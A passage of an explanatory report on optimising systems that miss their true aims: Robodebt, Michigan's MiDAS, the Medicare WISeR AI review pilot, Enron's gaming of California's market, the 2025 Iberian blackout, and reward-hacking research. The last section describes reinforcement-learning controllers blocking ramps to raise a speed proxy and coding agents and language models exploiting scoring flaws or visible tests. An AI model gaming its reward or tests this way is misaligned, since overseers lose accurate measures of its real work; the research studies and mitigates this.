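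The second decision led to a full investigation, which ended in March 2026. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Neither will be prosecuted, because key admissions they made to the investigators can't be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

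The other four, including Morrison, were not corrupt. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said the report cleared him of misleading cabinet and showed that his evidence about the long-standing use of averaging was not untrue. Holmes's narrower criticism was that a minister who had read that the plan needed legislation should have asked what had changed, and the absence of corruption does not by itself answer it.

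Australian practice has changed more visibly than the law on automated decisions. The tax office and Services Australia no longer match yearly income records as they did under the scheme. In July 2019 they began to switch to data from Single Touch Payroll, through which employers report wages each payday. This greatly reduces the need to guess when someone earned their money. According to the NACC summary, the government has also carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how departments respond to the Ombudsman. These included attaching legal advice to cabinet proposals, which could have exposed the problem in 2015.

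Holmes had also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* noted that this body did not yet exist when the NACC first declined to investigate. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*. The completed reforms would make it harder to hide legal advice about a new scheme, but would do less to reveal a bad formula if nobody had sought legal advice on it.

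### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt. From October 2013, its unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, checked for fraud and decided many cases without human review. It spread a person's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter and could treat a failure to answer its questionnaire as evidence of fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits. The state's unemployment agency later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong.

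This figure isn't directly comparable with the 95% from the Australian test in 2014. The Australian figure counts debts that differed by any amount from a manual calculation. Michigan's counts fraud accusations that were not upheld, and some of the people accused may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake. But both systems treated a mismatch between records as evidence against a person and put the burden of responding on people who had recently been out of work.

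### Paying companies to avert Medicare spending

A newer programme gives private companies a direct financial interest in savings. Medicare is the US federal health insurance for people over 65 and some people with disabilities. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. A different technology company in each of six states uses AI to help review requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

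A doctor can ask for approval before treatment, or treat first and face a review before Medicare pays. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* lists the safeguards. Medicare's coverage rules stay the same, and emergency care is exempt. Software may not make the final decision to refuse payment, which must rest on a licensed clinician's recommendation. CMS also says it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026).

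CMS has good reason to look for waste. The health policy organisation KFF found that the treatments in the pilot cost Medicare $12.3 billion nationally in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of this, and the other treatments, including the injections, for about $2 billion. The average price of a skin substitute service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years.

The companies receive a share of the savings from claims they deny. The share is up to 25%, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the pilot. The article also quotes CMS's actuary, who warned in records released after a lawsuit that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

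The penalty needed to remove this incentive depends on how often patients appeal and win. Suppose a company with a 25% share earns $500 each time it wrongly refuses a $2,000 injection, but loses that share and pays a penalty if the patient wins an appeal. If one in ten of these patients appeals and wins, the company keeps $4,500 from the other nine refusals. The penalty therefore has to exceed $4,500, more than twice the price of the injection, to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. If only one in fifty patients appeals and wins, it has to exceed $24,500. A low appeal rate can mean that the decisions are good or that patients have given up, so a penalty based on appeals is weakest when patients find it hardest to complain.

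The first independent results cover January to June 2026. In a letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026), Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared changes in the six states with changes in the rest of the country. Steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to their earlier level, and the other targeted treatments by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers saw no significant change in treatments that did not need approval, so the pilot very probably caused the fall. Neprash said that whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary is "the key question we can't yet answer". Volume would fall whether the companies refused useless injections, refused useful ones or made the paperwork so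 tiresome that doctors stopped applying.

Evidence of mistakes and delays has emerged, but it does not yet show how common they are. Within three months CMS had queried at least four of the six companies or asked them for plans to correct problems, including slow responses and technical failures, according to records from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that an estimated 62% of requests in Texas were approved on the first attempt, although some of the rest may have lacked documents. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes how Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had to make an extra five-hour round trip for an injection he had been receiving every quarter for years. In the same article, Abe Sutton, the CMS official in charge,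 says the aim is to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

An independent panel could test this by reviewing a random sample of refusals. The reviewers would need to have no share in the savings and would also have to look for patients whose doctors had never applied.

WISeR faced outside scrutiny much sooner than Robodebt did. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, determined that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. About six months after the launch, CMS ordered Virtix Health, the company responsible for Washington state, to correct its slow reviews. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* adds that more than 60 members of Congress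 have asked CMS to wind down the pilot by the end of 2026. CMS has declined to publish its contracts with the companies, and it reportedly plans to extend the reviews to cancer care and MRI scans.

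## Electricity: California's gamed market and the Iberian blackout of 2025

The people who run an electricity grid may have only seconds to stop a failure, compared with the nearly five years Australian officials had to stop Robodebt. A grid stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. The optimising system here consists of a market designed to find the cheapest supply, a grid operator that adjusts the result, and thousands of automatic devices that respond to conditions on the wires.

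### How a grid is run

Power plants offer electricity at a price, and the market accepts the cheapest offers until they cover the expected demand. The main constraint is that each line in the network can carry only so much power. Suppose a southern city needs 900 megawatts (MW). Northern plants could supply all of it at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line to the city carries only 600 MW. The operator has to buy the other 300 MW from a southern plant at $60, which raises the cost from $18,000 to $30,000 an hour. A line that has reached its limit is called congested.

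A market sets these plans in advance, and automatic devices respond to changes from second to second. Some of these devices steady the frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second (50 in Europe and 60 in North America). When demand exceeds supply, frequency falls across the whole grid, and power plants respond by producing more. If it falls too far, automatic switches called relays cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest.

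Other devices hold steady the voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires. Voltage differs from place to place, so a plant in another region may do little to control it. Too much voltage can damage equipment, so relays disconnect a power plant when the voltage passes a set level.

### California, 2000 and 2001

California opened its electricity market to competition in 1998. Two years later, wholesale prices soared, and rolling blackouts followed. One weakness was how the grid operator paid traders to relieve congestion. In the example above, a trader who sends 100 MW from south to north makes room for another 100 MW of cheap northern power to go south. This saves $4,000 an hour, so the operator can pay up to that much. An honest trader would make little from the payment, because they would have to buy power at $60 and sell it at $20.

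Traders at the energy company Enron used a scheme they called Death Star to collect the payment without the loss. They scheduled power northwards through California, against the congestion, and simultaneously scheduled the same amount back to its starting point over lines outside the operator's territory. This added no generation or consumption. The real flow on the congested line stayed the same, while the operator's records showed spare room that didn't exist. This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, with scheduled relief as the proxy for real relief. Associated Press (2003) describes an internal Enron memo that also covered schemes to create congestion, which a trader could do by scheduling more power over a line than they meant to use.

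The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets in the United States, investigated. In *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), its staff concluded that significant manipulation had been possible only because supply was short, the market design was flawed and the rules were inconsistent. According to FERC (2020), the market worked well until May 2000, by which time a drought had cut hydropower. Shortage, inadequate infrastructure and bad rules then triggered the crisis, and manipulation prolonged it and made it more expensive.

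The effects of scarcity and gaming on prices are harder to separate. *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (Gelinas, 2003) reported that natural gas at the California border sold for far more than the cost of transporting it there, partly because traders had misreported deals and made sham ones. Gas-fired plants passed the higher cost on in their electricity prices, so some of what looked like the effect of a fuel shortage came from manipulation of the gas market. The investigation did not cover whether companies had kept plants idle to raise prices, which FERC was examining separately.

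FERC capped wholesale prices across the West in June 2001, and the crisis soon ended. A cap can't end a drought, so the timing suggests that scarcity wasn't the only cause. But the timing doesn't show which cause was largest, because a cap makes gaming and idling plants less profitable and also limits what sellers can charge in a real shortage.

### Reactive power and the Spanish rules

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Unlike California's crisis, this failure did not require anyone to cheat. European grid operators describe it as the first blackout of its kind, caused by voltage that was too high. Their association, ENTSO-E, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by members from Austria and Hungary, whose grids the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026.

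The explanation depends on reactive power, which is power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines without doing any lasting work. Engineers measure it in megavars (Mvar). Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

Power lines do both. For each conductor, a line's net production of reactive power is roughly

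Q = BV² − XI²

V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are constants that depend on the line. The current appears only in the second term, the absorption. If the current halves, the absorption falls to a quarter, and the line becomes a net source of reactive power, or a larger one if it already was. Lightly loaded lines therefore raise the voltage. A higher voltage also increases the first term, which raises the voltage a little further.

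Grid operators can absorb the surplus with shunt reactors, large coils that they switch on when the voltage is high. Conventional plants, such as gas and nuclear stations, can also absorb it, as can the inverters that connect solar panels and many wind turbines to the grid.

Spain's rules required renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in a fixed ratio to their output. A solar plant that absorbed 20 Mvar while producing 100 MW would absorb only 10 Mvar at 50 MW, whether the grid's voltage was low, normal or dangerously high. A plant in voltage-control mode would absorb more as the voltage rose.

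Conventional plants had a more useful duty under a rule known as P.O. 7.4, which required them to meet a reactive power target at least 75% of the time. According to the ENTSO-E expert panel's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the rule did not specify how quickly a plant should respond, and a plant that missed its target paid no penalty.

At noon on a sunny day, a market that buys the cheapest power will buy solar. Under these rules, solar plants could not react to voltage, so the operator, Red Eléctrica, had to schedule some conventional plants for voltage control even when they hadn't sold power in the market.

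### The half hour before the collapse

The morning of 28 April was typical for spring. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which follows the panel's earlier factual report, says that rising renewable output lowered prices and raised Spain's exports to about 5,000 MW. A conventional unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that another unit replaced it overnight, and that Red Eléctrica decided after security checks that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

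Voltages became more variable from about 9:00. Shortly after 10:30, part of the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network came close to 435 kV, Spain's upper limit.

Two oscillations followed. Between 12:03 and 12:08, power, voltage and frequency in Spain and Portugal swung about once every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this to unstable power electronics in one area of southern Spain. Between 12:19 and 12:22, distant parts of the European grid swung against each other more slowly, about once every five seconds. Large swings can break a grid apart, so the operators in Spain and France had to stop them.

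They followed their shared protocol by reducing exports to France, switching on extra lines in southern Spain and setting the direct-current link between the countries to carry a fixed amount of power. The oscillations died down, but the voltage rose. The formula above shows why. If the current on one line divides equally between two identical lines, they absorb half as much reactive power in total and produce twice as much. Lower exports also reduced the current, so the lines absorbed even less.

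Voltage had dipped during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some of the shunt reactors. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest was available, but staff had to decide to connect each reactor and then switch it on by hand.

None of this looked like an emergency at 12:32:00, when the voltage on the 400-kV grid was below 420 kV and there were no notable oscillations. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the operators had calculated that morning that the system was secure against the loss of any single line or plant. The system presumably met that standard, but the standard did not cover many plants disconnecting for the same reason.

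### From the first rise to the blackout

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* draws on the final report to describe the next 90 seconds. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW within a minute. At the ratio in the example above, this would have removed about 100 Mvar of absorption. Smaller plants also began to disconnect from the grid.

| Time | Event | Power lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|
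| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants drop out, and local networks draw more from the main grid | about 525 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the wind and solar plants behind it | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
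| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | The lines to Morocco and then the alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops | |

The first figure includes 317 MW that may have been rooftop solar switching off, a real increase in demand, or both. In total, Spain lost about 2,500 MW, roughly a tenth of its demand, before the power systems began to separate. It then lost the rest of its generation within seconds.

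A relay disconnected the Granada transformer because it measured too much voltage on the transformer's lower-voltage side. On the 400-kV side the voltage was 417.9 kV, within even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. The relay protected the equipment behind it, but it also cut off plants that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose on the rest of the grid.

Disconnections cascade as long as each one raises the voltage past the next relay's setting. Suppose the voltage is 432 kV, each plant that disconnects raises it by 2 kV, and four plants have relays set to 432, 433, 435 and 437 kV. The first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 434 kV. This disconnects the second, the voltage rises to 436 kV, and the third and fourth follow. If the other three relays had been set to 440 kV, the voltage would have stopped at 434 kV.

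Spain had left very little margin between normal operating voltages and those at which plants could disconnect. Its grid could run at up to 435 kV, and plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Many relays didn't meet even this requirement, because they were set to disconnect plants at lower voltages or to do so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the applicable rules.

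The panel found that the emergency plans in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. As Spain lost generation, its frequency fell, and relays cut off customers in the planned order. This is the right response to a shortage of power, but it tends to raise the voltage, because customers' equipment absorbs reactive power and the current it draws keeps the lines loaded. The direct-current link, still set to a fixed amount, kept exporting power to France during the shortage.

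The solar plants kept their fixed ratio, the operators followed their protocol and the customer relays responded to frequency, all as their rules required. Other parts of the system broke the rules, including the conventional plants that missed their targets and the badly set relays. Most of the relays that disconnected plants were there to protect one owner's equipment, and no device was responsible for the combined effect of these actions.

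People could have helped during the first minute if they had known what was coming. The operators had authority to switch on the remaining reactors throughout. The disconnection at Badajoz came nineteen seconds after the one at Granada, and less than two seconds later the cascade could no longer be stopped. Even if someone with full authority over every company had ordered a halt, and no software had blocked the order and no official had objected, it would have come too late.

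By 12:33:30 all of mainland Spain and Portugal was without power, with 25,638 MW lost in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Engineers rebuilt the grid in pieces, beginning with the connections to France and Morocco and with plants that can start without outside power. Several attempts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Phone systems had failed at local network companies and power plants, and solar plants that nobody could control disturbed the small restored areas. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m., almost 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's transmission grid at about 4:00 a.m., after more than 15 hours.

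### What the investigation could establish

ENTSO-E's briefing lists no AI system among the causes. The controllers and relays followed fixed rules, many of which consist of a single number. The chair of ENTSO-E's board said that nothing in the October 2025 findings pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

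The panel found no single root cause. Its simulations show that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that greater inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. The inertia result weakens a common argument against renewable energy, that solar panels lack inertia, although more conventional plants might still have helped by absorbing reactive power.

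Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants, and that the government and some experts rejected the connection. Renewable plants did contribute to the blackout, because most ran at a fixed power factor, as the rules required, and many disconnected early. ENTSO-E describes the remedies as already technically feasible, which suggests that the rules and settings were the main problem.

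The causes of many individual disconnections remain unknown. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that some plant owners had no recordings of the faults, and that some clocks were too inaccurate to put events in order. The panel can therefore be more confident about how the cascade worked than about which plants were right to disconnect.

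The official scale for grid incidents also does not cover part of what happened. gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a section of ENTSO-E's final report, states that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the high voltage that caused Spain's total blackout did not qualify. The earlier oscillations did not count either.

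### The dispute over responsibility

The panel's report assigns no liability, and the parties have blamed each other ever since. In its own June 2025 report, Red Eléctrica (2025) concluded that some plants had disconnected when they should not have and others had broken the voltage-control rule. It also concluded that its own planning had been normal and had assumed that every plant would comply.

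A Spanish government committee was more critical of the operator. Its report, as summarised in El Español's *La CNMC prepara expedientes sancionadores para los posibles responsables del 'gran apagón'* (2026), found that Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional plants that could control voltage. The number that ran was the lowest of the year, which left too little voltage control. The Spanish state owns 20% of Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, so the government had some reason to go easier on the operator.

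Red Eléctrica's president, Beatriz Corredor, defended the company before a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026. She argued that the grid had run with an equivalent number of such plants up to 300 times before, and that the blackout would not have happened if the generators had met their obligations (El Periódico, *Competencia reprocha a Red Eléctrica no haberle avisado antes del apagón*, 2026).

The first point is weaker than it sounds. If each occasion carried the same independent risk, 300 occasions without a blackout would still be compatible with a risk of about 1% each time. The safety margin can also shrink while the record stays good, especially when solar capacity is growing.

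Her second point may be true, but it doesn't clear the operator of blame. More scheduled plants, faster reactors or wider gaps between relay settings might each also have stopped the cascade. When several safeguards fail together, each party can say, perhaps correctly, that the blackout would not have happened if somebody else had done their job. Even a plant that complied with the old rule, by meeting its target 75% of the time, could still have reacted too slowly.

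The dispute extends to Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC. Corredor told the inquiry that the regulator should have detected the generators' failures, and that it had known since at least 2020 that the voltage rule was obsolete. Rocío Prieto, the CNMC's energy director, replied that it investigates problems after someone reports them, and that Red Eléctrica should have reported these. She said the rule had taken longer to revise than any other operating procedure because of its complexity. If both accounts are accurate, the operator could see before the blackout that plants were missing their targets but did not report them, and the regulator had the power to punish them but did not use it.

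The CNMC opened its first cases on 17 April 2026 and had 66 by mid-May. Renascença's *Espanha. Supervisor responsabiliza Red Eléctrica por falha grave no apagão* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica faced a charge of putting the electricity supply at risk and could be fined up to €60 million. The alleged failings included an error in scheduling plants.

The utilities Iberdrola, Endesa and Naturgy said the cases against them covered supposed faults going back to 2023, and companies accused the regulator, the CNMC, of spreading the blame. The CNMC says the charges do not mean these companies caused the blackout, according to González (2026) in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*. Repsol and Moeve, two large energy companies, had announced damages claims of €175 million and €50 million, but González notes that it was difficult to work out whom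 to sue.

Cándido reports in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout* that Corredor has accused the regulator, the CNMC, of a conflict of interest. The accusation has some force, because the CNMC is judging companies under a rule it was responsible for updating. Three CNMC staff and one person from Red Eléctrica also sat on ENTSO-E's panel, though the panel was large and had outside leaders.

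Potential fines had reached €558 million by June 2026, according to Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026). Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported in December that the first proposed penalties were for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) counts three cases in the most serious category, including those against Redeia and Iberdrola.

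### Changes since the blackout

The CNMC approved a new version of P.O. 7.4 after the blackout, in July 2025 according to El Periódico. It allows renewable plants to help control voltage and penalises plants that don't contribute as required. This addresses the fixed ratio directly, though each plant still has to change its settings and prove they work.

The panel recommended that plants use voltage control wherever possible, that Spain keep its 400-kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, and that operators check relay settings after every unexpected disconnection. It also recommended that shunt reactors switch on automatically, which a fixed rule can do without an AI agent. These recommendations are voluntary.

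Faster automation would have helped on 28 April, but every new automatic response can affect the others. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes one way to check for this: simulate a possible event, such as a plant disconnecting or a reactor switching, and calculate whether the voltage at any relay would pass its setting before the voltage controls could respond. In tests on four standard model grids and a larger one built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, the method caught every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time. A grid operator would need to know the actual relay settings to use it, and in Spain many of these differed from what the rules required.

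Restarting the grid is another weak point. The panel wants realistic tests, at least every three years, of the plants that restart the grid. In October 2026 the CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination of the recovery and warned that the restoration process had never been fully tested, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026).

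Red Eléctrica has meanwhile relied more on gas plants to keep the grid stable, which costs money. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator, the CNMC, cut the company's performance payment for 2025 by 84%, partly for this extra gas use and partly for poor forecasts. At the time, the CNMC was also pursuing the company for having put the supply at risk. Some of the extra gas use may have been wasteful, but a payment that falls whenever the operator buys more stability gives it a reason to run the grid with a thin margin again.

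## Simulated traffic control and the mathematics of an incomplete objective

Investigators of the Iberian blackout had to work with missing recordings and inaccurate clocks. Researchers who study failures in a simulator can record everything, and because they define the true aim themselves, they can measure how far a system drifts from it. The optimising system in this section is a computer program that learns to raise a score, with no ministry or company running it.

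In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. It gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the most total reward. Designers misspecify the reward when it doesn't accurately measure what they want. If the program then earns a high reward while doing badly at the real task, researchers call this reward hacking.

### Cars that stop on the ramp

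In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) asked whether reward hacking gets worse as programs become more capable. They used simulations of highway traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, along with an Atari video game. Each environment had a true reward, representing what the designers wanted, and at least one of the study's nine flawed proxies. Some proxies gave part of the true reward the wrong weight, while others replaced one quantity with another or measured too small an area. The researchers trained each program on a proxy alone, then scored its behaviour on both the proxy and the true reward.

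In the traffic simulator, cars from an on-ramp merge onto a highway. Most follow a standard formula for human driving. The program controls the rest, a small group of self-driving cars. It observes the positions and speeds of these cars and nearby vehicles, then sets the acceleration of each self-driving car. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), one of several later papers that reuse the simulator. One proxy replaced commuting time with the average speed of all cars.

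The program found that it could raise the average speed by stopping its cars on the ramp. Suppose there are 40 cars on the highway and ten on the ramp (the figures are invented). If the ten merge, everyone slows to 45 km/h, and a 15-kilometre trip takes 20 minutes. If a self-driving car stops at the head of the ramp, the ten ramp cars stand still and never arrive, while the highway cars travel at 75 km/h and finish in 12 minutes. The average speed of all 50 cars rises from 45 to 60 km/h.

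The pandemic simulator models people as they are exposed to a virus, fall ill and recover. At each of 192 steps, the program receives test results and raises, lowers or maintains the level of restrictions. The true reward balances the severity of infections against the drawbacks of restrictions, including political ones. One proxy left out the political drawbacks, and the program kept strict lockdowns in place even when few people were infected.

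Pan and colleagues made programs more capable by giving them larger neural networks, more training, more precise actions or less noisy observations. They didn't test every change in every simulation. They varied how precisely the program could set a car's acceleration in the traffic simulation, and tested longer training in the Atari game. More capable programs often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones.

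The traffic result also changed abruptly. Smaller networks let the ramp cars merge, but above a certain size the program blocked the ramp and the true reward collapsed. The change was presumably abrupt because a car that stops briefly and then merges slowly disturbs the highway more than one that merges smoothly. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as capability grew and the proxy reward rose, and in four of those five the true reward dropped suddenly. A city that tested a small controller and then bought a larger one could therefore have had no warning. With the other four proxies, greater capability did not cause this divergence, so a flawed proxy can also be harmless.

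### Keeping a controller close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) repeats the traffic and pandemic simulations and confirms the damage. The table gives median true rewards from five runs, and values closer to zero are better. The baseline controller imitates ordinary behaviour, such as human driving.

| Controller | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
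| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy but kept close to the baseline, best version | −1.15 | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 |

The traffic controller trained on average speed did 25 times worse on the true reward than the imitation of human drivers. Average speed was still a reasonable proxy, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. But drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently, so ordinary traffic data contain almost nothing about what happens when they do. The proxy's failure outside ordinary conditions is an example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

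Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a definition. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under baseline behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when a program trained on the proxy does worse than the baseline by the true reward. They also prove a limit on the damage:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the baseline, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. χ² measures how far the new controller departs from situations that are common under the baseline. It is the ratio of how often the new controller gets into each situation to how often the baseline does, averaged over the new controller's time, minus one.

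Suppose r is 0.8 and the controller gains one standard deviation on the proxy. If it gets into its typical situations twice as often as the baseline does, χ² is 1, and the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If it gets into them five times as often, χ² is 4, and the formula guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.25. The formula gives no guarantee for a controller that enters situations the baseline never reaches.

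Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward during training when the controller strays from familiar situations. In the traffic simulation, the best version achieved 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only 21%. Both figures are optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the type and strength of penalty, which a city can't do if it has no measure of what it really wants.

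Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct the proxy itself. They train a controller on it, compare its runs with those of a reference controller, and record which run in each pair is better. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, they add a correction that mainly lowers the score of the worse run, since flawed proxies usually reward something they shouldn't. They then train a new controller and repeat.

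The repaired proxies produced controllers that beat the reference in both simulators, and longer training on them did no harm. But in the insulin simulation, longer training eventually made results worse again. Expert judgements would have cost too much, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated all the verdicts on the runs from the true reward, with some random error. Real officials might disagree with one another, or fail to notice a short queue on a ramp.

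### Whether more capable programs do worse

Research in 2026 has complicated the finding that capability makes reward hacking worse, although most of it concerns language models rather than traffic controllers. *SpecBench* (2026) scored coding agents on tests they could work towards and on hidden tests of the same software. Nearly all did well on the first kind. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, but even the lowest rate, in a 32-billion-parameter model, was 11.9%.

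By contrast, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold in one coding environment. Visible hacking was substantial in a 7-billion-parameter model and greater in a 14-billion-parameter model. This resembles the 2022 jump, though the models differ too much in size to show how sudden the change is.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, does not infer a general effect of model size, because the models compared also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It gives more weight to the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comparison of two related DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. How hard training pushes a model towards a score may therefore matter more than the model's size, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

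The findings of 2022 and 2026 may both be right. A correct program passes every visible test, so a stronger coding model can get full marks by writing one. In the traffic simulator, though, blocking the ramp scores higher than any way of driving that lets everyone through. Greater capability probably helps when good work earns the top score, but when harmful behaviour earns it instead, a more capable program is more likely to find that behaviour.

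### Twelve units and three services

The average-speed proxy at least included every car, whereas *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that omit something people value. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the system's score counts only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, and each has a minimum.

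Suppose a city divides 12 units of money among three services, and its welfare is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts. The logarithm makes returns diminish, so going from one unit to two adds as much welfare as going from four to eight. Each service must receive at least 0.1 units. The best split is 4, 4, 4, with a welfare of about 4.16. Now a program takes over the budget, and its score counts only the first two services. It starts from a split of 3, 3, 6 and shifts money step by step.

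| Each counted service | Omitted service | Program's score | City's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2.20 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.95 | 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |

At first the program improves welfare, because the omitted service had more than its share. Once the allocation reaches 4, 4, 4, the program's score keeps rising while welfare falls. The last step raises the score by 0.16 and lowers the city's welfare by 2.15. An official judging the program by its early results would have had good reason to keep it.

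Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted service still had more money than its minimum, the system could raise its score by moving a little of that money to a counted service, so it would not have settled. The proof assumes that the score rises with every counted attribute and that every attribute uses some of the shared resource.

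Reaching the minimum isn't always harmful. If each unit did the same amount of good in any service, however much that service already had, total welfare would be 12 under both 4, 4, 4 and 5.95, 5.95, 0.1. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition formally requires that, for every level of welfare u, the set of feasible states with welfare of at least u is compact, which means closed and bounded.

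Diminishing returns can meet this condition. In the city, each tenfold cut in the floor lowers the final welfare by roughly another 2.3, without limit as the floor approaches zero. When the conditions hold, the result applies whichever attributes the score leaves out and however the program optimises it.

### Public budgets and the theorem's assumptions

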